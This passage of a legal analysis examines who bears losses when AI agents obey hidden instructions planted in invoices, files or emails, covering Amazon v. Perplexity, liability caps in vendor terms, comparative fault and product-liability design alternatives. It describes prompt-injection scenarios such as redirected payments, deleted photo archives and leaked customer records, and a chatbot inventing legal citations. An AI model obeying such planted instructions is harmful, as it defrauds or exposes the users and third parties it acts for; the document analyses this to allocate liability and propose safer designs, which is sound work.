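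In variant A there is no contract with the fraudster to enforce, but the real supplier has not been paid and can normally still demand the money from the consumer. American courts have sometimes softened that result. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker broke into a car dealer's email and sent false payment instructions to a buyer, who wired the hacker more than $700,000. A federal appeals court sent the case back for findings on which business had been better placed to prevent the fraud. If the altered invoice came from the supplier's own hacked account, a consumer could likewise argue that the supplier was better placed to prevent the fraud. Whether the bank must refund an authorised payment depends on separate rules.

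### Permission to use someone else's system

A user can approve what an agent does with their own account, but the account is hosted on a company's computers. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American dispute about whether the user's permission is enough. In October 2025, Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop disguising its Comet browser as Google Chrome and denying it any authorisation to enter the store or customers' accounts (Amazon, 2025). Amazon sued the following month.

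On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, which would apply until the case was decided. Cooley explains that she thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. In *Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook's users had let another company use their accounts, but the court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. The judges gave the example of a bank customer who lends a friend the key to a deposit box, but whose bank can still ban the friend from the building. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the order against Perplexity never took effect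 because higher courts stayed it.

The Ninth Circuit's reversal on 4 August rested on a preliminary question, who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not establish that a user's permission is enough. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains why the court concluded that it was the user. The user's browser fetched each page from Amazon. Comet's assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions but never contacted Amazon directly. The assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the federal anti-hacking statute applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. *Power Ventures* did not require a different answer because, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) points out, the court in that case had focused on authorisation and largely assumed that the company had accessed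 Facebook.

This victory for users may also expose them to liability, because they may need the site's permission if they are the ones accessing it. The judges cited the risk of criminal liability for users as a reason to read the statute narrowly. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The statute covers only intentional access, so a user whose agent followed hidden text into a forbidden area could argue that they never meant to go there. That defence would be weaker if the user had approved a full prompt naming the site and the action than if they had approved only a summary.

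On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Yona, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach with an amended complaint of 21 September that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and notified shoppers that unauthorised agents violate conditions the shoppers had accepted.

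The appeal judges had left that route open in a footnote, and it has worked before. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles, won an important appeal under the same anti-hacking statute. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

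## Can the terms of service make the user bear the loss?

hiQ lost because it had agreed to LinkedIn's terms. An agent's user has usually agreed to the tool vendor's terms too, and these may hold the user responsible for what the agent does and limit what the vendor pays. A vendor relying on them has to show that the user accepted them and that the law will enforce them.

### When a click forms a contract

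American courts ask whether a website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user did something that unambiguously showed agreement. The user need not have read the terms. Ticking a box next to "I agree to the terms of service" is nearly always enough. Most disputes involve a weaker design, in which a line of text near a button states that pressing it means accepting the linked terms.

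In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by clicking a button, and the only mention of licence terms was further down the page, where they had no reason to look. The federal appeals court in New York held that they had not agreed to the terms. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the same court held that a customer was bound by the terms, because an uncluttered phone screen displayed a notice of them and a clear link directly below the registration button.

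The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been stricter. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), it found no contract because the notice was in tiny grey type, the links did not look like links, and nothing explained that pressing "continue" meant agreeing. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a woman signed up for gym classes through a series of screens. One stated that she agreed to the terms by "signing up", but its button read "Continue". Two of the three judges held that none of the screens bound her. The third warned that the ruling would push websites towards tick boxes.

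In later rulings, the Ninth Circuit again refused to bind customers in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), while the Fourth Circuit upheld a streaming service's sign-up screen in *Dhruva v. CuriosityStream* (2025). Most of these companies wanted to force disputes into private arbitration, but the same test decides whether a limit on liability is part of the contract.

A vendor that has users tick a box to accept its terms can usually show that they agreed to them. It may have more trouble with customers who joined when the product was only a chatbot, before it added terms about agents. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon could not rely on updated terms because it had not shown that it gave a delivery driver adequate notice of them.

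### What vendors put in their terms

Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025 make the user responsible for "all Actions", meaning whatever the service does on the user's behalf. Under the same terms, users should not rely on those actions without independently checking them. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 require users to evaluate the model's output, with human review where appropriate. Microsoft's Copilot terms of October 2025 went further and described the product as "for entertainment purposes only".

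The limits on liability matter more to the consumer in variant A, who has lost 8,000. The last column below is based on a $20 monthly subscription paid for a full year.

| Consumer terms | Most the vendor will pay | For this subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | The previous 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | The previous six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
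| Google (US), May 2024 | The previous 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free | $20 |

Vendors revise these terms often, and a court would apply the version the user accepted. If the court enforces one of these limits, the consumer recovers at most 3% of the loss, even after proving the vendor was careless.

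The clause about responsibility for actions can be read to make the user answerable to other people for what the agent does, without waiving the user's claims against the vendor. In *Gross v. Sweet* (1979), New York's highest court let an injured parachute student sue his school despite a release he had signed, because the release did not make it unmistakably clear that it covered the school's own negligence.

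### Limits in American law

A court can refuse to enforce an *unconscionable* term. Most states require some unfairness in the term itself and some in how the parties made the contract, such as hidden terms or no chance to negotiate. Consumers can usually show that the contract was made unfairly, since vendors offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. It is harder to show that the term itself is unfair, because a limit on liability helps keep a $20 service cheap, and courts have long accepted that justification. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most states apply to sales of goods, presumes that a term is unconscionable if it excludes compensation for personal injuries caused by consumer goods. It has no such presumption for lost money, and an online agent may not count as goods.

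Separate rules restrict *exculpatory clauses*, which release a party from liability for its own wrongdoing. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down a release that a hospital had required from a patient, because the public needed the service and the patient had no real power to refuse. Consumers need AI agents less than they need hospitals, so *Tunkl* probably doesn't yet apply to the terms of service for agents. It might if banks or public services began requiring people to use them.

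Gross negligence is a more promising argument for the user. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the mother of a disabled girl who drowned at a city camp had signed a release. The California Supreme Court held that the release could not cover gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. Leaving the account number off an approval prompt is probably ordinary negligence the first time. If the vendor knew that customers were losing money through the same screen and left it unchanged, a court could well call that gross negligence. The same court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that even a contract between businesses cannot limit damages for wilful injury, but a vendor with a poor prompt rarely intends harm.

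American consumers therefore face a real risk that the limit will hold against an ordinary negligence claim. They may also have to bring the claim alone, because OpenAI's American terms require arbitration and bar class actions unless the user opts out in time. Federal law has largely protected such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Few lawyers would take variant B's claim for 3,000 on its own.

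### Limits in Europe and Britain

European consumers have much stronger protection. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. A term that limits the vendor's liability to $240 for an $8,000 loss that its screen helped cause may well be unfair.

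An unfair term does not bind the consumer. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may not rewrite such a term to make it fair, so a vendor that sets its liability limit too low risks having no limit. The consumer must still establish that the vendor is liable under national law. For claims under the new Product Liability Directive, a separate rule forbids excluding liability by contract.

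Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and some firmer rules. A business that supplies a service must use reasonable care and skill, and section 57 stops it from excluding that duty or limiting its liability to less than the price paid. A higher limit must still be fair. Section 46 could help the user in variant B, because it entitles consumers to repair or compensation when digital content they were supplied damages their device or other digital content, if reasonable care would have prevented the damage. A court would have to decide whether an online agent is digital content or a service, and whether family photos count as digital content.

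Under section 65, a consumer also does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to or knowing about a term that tries to exclude or restrict liability for negligence. A British vendor therefore could not establish the consent defence just by pointing to a warning in its terms.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices but keep the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which the Commission's review found still necessary. It also contains the first EU consumer rules written for AI agents.

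Article 26 covers software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that when consumers first use such an agent, they would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a certain price, for example) or none. They could change this choice at any time. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the consumer chose. The recitals, which explain the articles, add that consumers never waive their rights by using an agent, even one that acts alone.

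Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the proposed act would require an agent to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity, before asking for confirmation. The rules would apply even to an agent whose user approves every purchase. This would bring shopping agents' confirmation requests closer to a full prompt, but a full prompt also identifies the source of the instruction.

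Article 26 would have little effect on the running case. The consumer in variant A is paying an existing invoice, not making a new contract, and the article excludes financial services. Variant B involves no contract with a seller, and the user in variant C is an employee, not a consumer. The article would matter more if hidden text made a shopping agent order the wrong goods.

Article 10 may be more useful. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban all businesses from designing online interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A consumer could use the ban against a prompt that reads only "Pay invoice 4471". The vendor would again blame the hidden text, but that defence would be weaker if it knew such attacks were common and still left the account number out of the prompt. A breach would automatically count as an unfair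 practice, and in large cross-border cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Some critics think the proposal expects too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that its remedy for addictive features is largely to let users turn them off, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. She leaves the agent rules for separate analysis, but letting consumers choose how often to confirm an agent's actions raises a similar problem, because someone who chooses to confirm everything may soon stop reading the prompts.

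The proposal also leaves much of the liability question open. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, had warned that existing EU rules give little guidance on how to divide a loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller. It added that EU law protects consumers from manipulative design but gives their agents no similar protection against prompt injection. Article 26 regulates what the consumer chooses and sees, which could help to prove that a vendor broke the rules, but it does not set out each party's share of a loss.

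None of this is law yet. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. The whole Act would bind businesses by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

### How business contracts pass the loss along

The small firm in variant C gets little of this protection, because consumer law generally doesn't cover businesses. The OpenAI and Google terms in the table also require businesses, but not consumers, to give an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim.

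Contracts between tool vendors and model providers contain similar clauses. In its business terms of November 2023, OpenAI promised to defend its customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property. In return, a customer that built an application on OpenAI's models had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims about that application. Each side's general liability was limited to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, but the limit did not apply to indemnities.

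Suppose the firm in variant C pays its customers the full 40,000 and then claims against the tool vendor. If the firm pays 500 a month for the agent and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, it recovers at most 6,000 and bears the other 34,000. If the customers instead sue the model provider and win, the provider may demand the 40,000 from the vendor under an indemnity, and the vendor may have a matching indemnity from the firm. Either way, the firm whose employee clicked "approve" can end up bearing most of the loss, although it had the least influence over how the agent worked.

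Courts limit these clauses. Many American states require very clear wording before an indemnity covers the protected party's own negligence. In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a limit on liability in a business's standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, which cost the council about £1.3 million. The court rejected the supplier's £100,000 limit on liability, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. A small firm facing a large AI company could make a similar argument. But courts usually hold businesses with equal bargaining power to what they signed, as the Court of Appeal did in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001).

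### Why the terms cannot bind the injured customers

The customers in variant C never accepted the vendor's terms. The US Supreme Court stated the principle in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002): "It goes without saying that a contract cannot bind a nonparty." English law has the same basic rule. A 6,000 limit on liability between the firm and the vendor therefore doesn't reduce the customers' 40,000 claim against either company. An indemnity doesn't reduce it either, because it only determines who pays in the end. If the company that gave the indemnity is bankrupt, the company that the customers successfully sued still owes them the money.

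The customers' own contract with the small firm could limit their claims. It might also protect the firm's suppliers, including the vendor, since both American and English law let a contract protect third parties in some circumstances. The vendor would then be relying on terms the customers had accepted, and those terms would have to pass the same tests of notice and fairness.

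## When is the user at fault for approving?

A vendor with no consent defence and no enforceable term can still argue that the user's careless approval caused part of the loss. In variants A and B, how much this reduces the user's compensation depends on which state's or country's law applies. In variant C, the same carelessness can make the employee and the employer liable to the customers.

Victims are at fault if they took less care of their own interests than a reasonable person would have in the same position, and if this contributed to the loss. The defendant normally has to prove both points. The second matters a great deal here because a consumer who approved "Pay invoice 4471" without reading it may have been careless, but reading it would not have prevented the loss.

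### How the user's share changes the award

Under the harshest rule, a user who is even 1% at fault generally recovers nothing from the vendor. The rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), in which an English court refused compensation to a man who had ridden hard into a pole that the defendant had left across the road, because a careful rider would have seen it. American courts adopted the rule in the nineteenth century. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still keep it, according to *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States*, a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer last updated in June 2026. In North Carolina, the rule does not apply if the defendant was grossly negligent, according to the law firm White and Williams.

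Ten states, including California and (for most claims) New York, apply pure comparative fault, which reduces the award by the user's percentage of fault, however high it is. Another ten, including Georgia and Colorado, have a 50% bar, under which the user recovers nothing if their share is 50% or more. Twenty-five, including Texas and Florida, have a 51% bar, under which the user recovers nothing only if their share is more than 50%. South Dakota compares the two sides' fault only if the user's was slight. Louisiana moved from pure comparative fault to the 51% bar for accidents on or after 1 January 2026, so the date of a loss can determine whether the user recovers anything there.

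Britain abandoned the complete bar with the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, and Goudkamp (2015) observes that the rules have hardly changed since. The court reduces the damages by as much as it thinks "just and equitable" given the claimant's share in the responsibility. The Act sets no threshold, so a claimant who is mostly to blame can still recover something. It does not extend to Northern Ireland, which has a similar statute.

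The table applies these rules to the loss of 8,000 in variant A. It counts only the user and the vendor, although some courts would also give the content author a share.

| Rule | User 10% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | 7,200 | 4,000 | 3,200 |
| 51% bar | 7,200 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 50% bar | 7,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete bar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Britain's 1945 Act | 7,200 | 4,000 | 3,200 |

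Small differences in blame can therefore have large effects. In Texas, a consumer whose share rises from 50% to 51% loses the remaining 4,000. Jurors may try to avoid that result. Best and Donohue (2012) found in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* that juries in states with such a threshold were substantially less likely to assign the victim more than 50% of the blame.

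A limit on liability in the terms of service can make the user's share of the blame irrelevant. As the British Act is worded, the court first reduces the damages for the user's fault and then applies any valid contractual limit. If a £240 limit were enforceable, a consumer who was half to blame for an £8,000 loss would have the damages reduced to £4,000 and then to £240, the same amount a blameless consumer would receive.

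In a contract claim, English courts can reduce damages for the user's own fault if the vendor's contractual duty was the same as its duty of care in negligence (*Vesta v Butcher*, 1989). They normally cannot if the vendor broke a strict promise, which it could break without being careless (*Barclays Bank v Fairclough*, 1995). A consumer in variant B who can show that the agent was not of satisfactory quality under the Consumer Rights Act may therefore avoid the argument about whether approving was careless.

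### Was the user the last person able to stop it?

The vendor's most natural argument is that the user had the last chance to prevent the loss and was the only one who knew which supplier they meant to pay.

Common-law courts once gave decisive weight to who had the last chance to avoid the harm. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), a man left his donkey with its feet tied on a public road, and a wagon driver going too fast killed it. The owner won despite his own carelessness, because the driver could still have avoided the animal. At the time, a victim's carelessness normally barred any recovery, and this rule protected some careless victims from that result. Most places that now divide the loss by fault no longer need the rule, and they treat who acted last as one fact among several.

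Having the last chance to stop an action also means little if the user lacks the information to use it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach to negligence in which a person is responsible only if they caused the damage and were able to understand and avoid its reasonably foreseeable consequences. A consumer who approves a payment from a summary prompt meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because they could stop the payment but had no way of seeing that they should.

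The user's approval wasn't the last step either. After the click, the vendor's software still had to send the payment instruction, and it had the account number that the summary left out. It could have compared that number with the one on the supplier's previous invoices and stopped if they differed. The vendor also decided that a human would make the final check and what that human would see, so it should not be able to shift the blame to the user simply by putting an approval button at the end of the process.

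The vendor's argument that the user had the last chance to stop the action is much stronger when the approval prompt shows the action in full. If the screen shows an unfamiliar payee for a supplier the user has paid for years, the user knows something the vendor doesn't. Courts should give that last chance weight in proportion to what the user could have noticed.

### What should raise or lower the user's share?

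Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment of liability, courts should consider how aware each party was of the risk and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. English judges similarly weigh how blameworthy each party was and how much it contributed to the harm. Neither approach produces an exact percentage of responsibility, but both help organize the facts of an approval.

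Whether the user is at fault depends first on what the approval prompt showed. If it gave only a summary and no further details were available, the user should bear no responsibility, or almost none, because even careful reading would not have revealed the fraud. If the details were one click away, the user's fault depends on whether they had a reason to open them. An invoice for 8,000 from a new supplier gives more reason to check than a monthly phone bill.

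A mismatch can also be visible but hard to notice. Few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart, so a wrong one may not stand out. A consumer who overlooks it seems closer to 10% at fault than to 50%. If the user approved despite a plain statement in the prompt that the account differed from the one on earlier invoices, 60% would be defensible. In variant B, a photo archive is easier to miss in a list of 400 folders than in a list of four. Given the research on fatigue from repeated prompts, missing a detail on the fiftieth request of the day is less blameworthy than missing it on the first, particularly if the vendor could have asked less often.

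A user who switches confirmations off gives up a chance to catch the error. Yao would let that choice increase the user's share of fault, on the same conditions he sets for an assumption-of-risk defence. But switching them off must have contributed to the loss. If the missing prompt would have read only "Pay invoice 4471", the user would probably have approved it and suffered the same loss. The user's share should also be lower if the vendor turned confirmations off by default or repeatedly recommended turning them off.

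Similarly, someone who grants broad permissions, by connecting every bank account and telling the agent to handle whatever arrives, puts more money at risk. They are more at fault than someone who allowed payments only up to 500, provided the product offered such a limit. But a permission that the task required should not count against the user. An agent cannot pay invoices without some access to money, so the consumer in variant A was not careless merely for granting that access.

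A user's carelessness before approving can count as well. In variant B, the vendor may ask why the consumer kept no backup of irreplaceable photos. In the English case *Froom v Butcher* (1976), a driver who had not worn a seat belt was not to blame for the collision, but the Court of Appeal reduced his damages because a belt would have lessened his injuries. It suggested a 25% reduction where a belt would have prevented the injuries altogether. A court could treat a missing backup similarly, although an agent's user may reasonably have believed that the vendor's storage service kept copies.

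Whether the user is at fault depends on evidence of what the user saw, and the vendor usually holds that evidence. Yao proposes that vendors keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, permissions, approvals and the agent's actions. If the log is missing or selective, he would let the court infer that the missing records would have hurt the vendor's case. That seems right, because a user can rarely prove what a screen briefly showed months earlier.

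### Is a careless click a failure to discover a defect?

The user's position may improve if the claim is for a defective product, assuming a court accepts that an agent is a product. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts sets out the traditional American rule of strict liability for products. Under its comment n, a user whose only carelessness is failing to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, keeps the whole claim, but a user who discovers the defect, understands the danger and unreasonably carries on loses it completely.

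In *McCown v. International Harvester Co* (1975), Pennsylvania's highest court justified the lenient half of the rule by reasoning that people assume the products they buy are safe, so the law should not require them to search for defects. Oregon's highest court had adopted both halves in *Findlay v. Copeland Lumber Company* (1973). Several states kept the lenient half after they adopted comparative fault. *Product Liability*, a 1987 survey, reports that courts in West Virginia, Florida and Minnesota compared other kinds of fault but not a failure to discover a defect.

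The two categories leave out a good deal of ordinary carelessness, as the Texas Supreme Court recognised in *General Motors Corporation v. Sanchez* (1999). Lee Sanchez got out of his pickup truck to close a gate, thinking the truck was in "park". The gear lever slipped into reverse, and the truck pinned him against the gate and killed him. The jury found the transmission defective but put half the responsibility on Sanchez, who had taken none of the precautions in the owner's manual, such as setting the parking brake. The court held that he had no duty to look for a defect in the transmission but did have a duty to secure a parked vehicle, whether or not it was defective. The court therefore cut the compensation by 50%.

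The Restatement (Third) on product liability, published in 1998, dropped comment n. Under section 17, a user's failure to take reasonable care can reduce the award whether or not the user knew of the defect. Knowingly facing a danger also counts as fault to be compared with that of the other parties, though a state's own rules may still bar the claim. Comment d to the section keeps some of the old protection by requiring evidence that the user's failure to discover the defect was unreasonable. It says that buyers generally have little reason to expect a defect in a new product.

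When a user approves an action from a summary prompt, their carelessness resembles a failure to discover a defect. The agent has followed a stranger's instructions, its screen has left out the one detail that would show this, and the user has not realised that anything is wrong. Under comment n, the award should stay at 8,000. The result should usually be the same under the Third Restatement, because a reasonable person could not have discovered the problem from that screen.

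A full prompt brings the case closer to *Sanchez*. The vendor can argue that people should check the payee on a large payment regardless of who prepared it, much as drivers should set the parking brake. The user can reply that the court in *Sanchez* expected more of drivers because they hold licences and owe special duties to the public, whereas nobody needs a licence to use an agent. The user can add that the vendor included the prompt partly because agents can obey hidden text, so asking the user to catch the result means asking them to guard against the defect. That reply is a good one, but I would not excuse a user who overlooked a plain warning that the payee had changed.

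Vendors' public warnings about prompt injection also weaken comment d's assumption that buyers have no reason to be on guard. But, as with assumption of risk, a general warning does not mean the user knew of the particular danger. Under comment n, only a user who suspected the invoice and unreasonably approved it anyway would lose the whole claim.

### What a professional has to check

Courts expect more of people who approve something within their own profession. The best-known example involving AI is Judge Kevin Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the plaintiff, researched a court filing with ChatGPT, which invented several judicial decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reviewing it only for style. LoDuca had not looked up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

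LoDuca is the closer parallel to a user who clicks "approve", because he signed work that he had not prepared or properly checked. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure the accuracy of what they file. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

Schwartz's conduct does not count as checking. He searched for one of the decisions, could not find it and cited it anyway. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. A bookkeeper who doubts an account number and asks the agent to confirm it would make the same mistake. The bookkeeper should instead call the supplier on a number from an earlier, trusted record.

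*Mata* is useful mainly as evidence of the care that a competent lawyer should take. It does not establish that one careless approval makes a professional liable for damages. Judge Castel was enforcing a rule that protects the courts, and because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith. He found it partly because the lawyers stood by the false cases after their opponent had questioned them. The case also differs from one involving malicious content because no third party had planted the false material.

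Lack of time may reduce the consequences of a failure without excusing it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached their professional duties but fined only two. The third said he had received the filing at the last minute, and took responsibility for its errors.

Lawyers can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised when AI invents citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about such citations held about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 2026, according to the company Vaquill AI. Fewer bookkeepers will have heard of text hidden in an invoice. But fraudsters were changing bank details on invoices long before AI agents existed,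 so a professional who pays bills should know to verify a change however it arrives.

### When the user's approval harms other people

To win a negligence claim, the customers in variant C must show that the employee took less care than a reasonable person in that job would have. This would be fairly easy if the full approval prompt listed customers' account details and an outside address. If it showed only "Send weekly update", the employee may not have been negligent.

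The customers also need a court willing to compensate financial loss from a data leak. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed such a claim in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), holding that an employer had to take reasonable care of the personal data it collected from its workers. Courts elsewhere in the United States have disagreed about such claims.

If the employee was negligent, the small firm is probably liable too. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The rule does not cover an employee who was pursuing their own purposes instead of doing the job. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket was not vicariously liable for an employee who had published payroll data out of a grudge. The employee in variant C was trying to do the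 job, so the firm could not use that exception.

Vicarious liability depends on the employee's fault, so a prompt that hides the leak also weakens this claim against the firm. The customers would then have to show that the firm itself was careless. They might point out that it let one agent read customer records, read emails from unknown senders and send messages, or that it expected one person to approve hundreds of messages a day. In Britain and the EU, data protection law may also give them a direct claim against the firm.

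The firm might try to blame the agent by using Yao's comparison of it to an independent contractor, since people who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' carelessness. That comparison would not excuse the firm's own carelessness in choosing the agent or setting its permissions. A California statute, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This applies to the firm, the vendor and the model provider.

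The employee's mistake can count against the firm a second time. Suppose the firm spends 10,000 on notifying customers and sues the vendor in negligence to recover it. A court would treat the employee's carelessness as the firm's. If the court sets the firm's share of the fault at 30%, and the contract does not limit the claim, the firm recovers 7,000 in California and nothing in Virginia.

The employee is less likely to bear the loss personally. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords let an employer recover from its careless driver the damages it had paid for his mistake. But British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. California goes further and generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs.

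## When are the tool vendor and the model provider liable in the United States and Britain?

A blameless user can recover losses from the companies only if a legal rule makes them liable. In the United States, claimants can argue that the agent was a defective product, or that a company failed to warn of a danger or was negligent. A defective-product claim focuses on the agent's design instead of the company's conduct, which often helps claimants. But it applies only to products, and an online agent is not obviously a product.

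### Is an agent a product?

The Restatement (Third) on product liability defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other items, such as electricity, also count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the information in a book is not a product. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which pilots use like an instrument, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product, as the charts are.

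The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. Sewell Setzer, aged 14, killed himself after months of conversations with the chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service, but Judge Anne Conway allowed the product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of design choices included failing to confirm users' ages and giving them no way to exclude indecent content.

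On that reasoning, an agent's permissions and approval prompt are part of its design. Omitting an account number from the prompt resembles omitting an age check. A false summary is harder to classify because the complaint is about words, though Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent. Conway decided only whether the claims could proceed if the mother's allegations were true. She refused in July 2025 to certify an immediate appeal, as the National Law Review notes, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Chambers' practitioner guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) treats the ruling as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centred approach from social media to AI, but one trial judge's decision is weak support for that conclusion.

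Later cases have not settled the question. In March 2026 a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the court was unwilling to extend product liability to social media. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) is an order grouping several suits against OpenAI, and its title does not mean the court has found ChatGPT to be a product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit, but that dispute was about a related case in state court. All the AI cases here concern what a chatbot told someone, and no appeal court appears to have decided whether an agent that acts for its user is a product.

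### Could the vendor have designed the agent more safely?

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. To apply this *risk-utility test*, a court weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the safer design's added expense and any loss of convenience or usefulness. The claimant normally has to identify the alternative. But in California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

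This test can be applied to permissions and approval prompts because they are ordinary software. A programmer could find the line of code that leaves out the account number. AI developers may reasonably object that the test doesn't fit the language model itself. The National Law Review describes the argument that nobody can trace a particular output to specific code, so nobody can identify what the developer should have designed differently.

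The claimants in the running case could propose these alternatives.

| Alternative design | A (payment) | B (deleted files) | C (leaked customer data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The agent pays only accounts the consumer has already used | The agent moves files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days | An agent that has read outside email cannot send customer records |
| Full prompt | The screen shows the account number and that it came from an attachment | The screen lists the photo archive separately, with its size | The screen shows the recipient, the records and where they came from |
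| Blocking untrusted instructions | The software rejects bank details from an email until someone verifies them | The software rejects deletion lists found inside files | The software rejects message text supplied by a stranger |

Narrower permissions are the claimant's most promising alternative because they work even if the model obeys the hidden text and the user clicks without looking. They also match David C's advice to keep privileged tools away from software that reads outsiders' email. The vendor can correctly reply that an agent is less useful if it can't pay new suppliers, but the vendor could require a separate check on new payees and let payments to known ones go through. In variant B, the 30-day bin would use some storage and hardly inconvenience the user.

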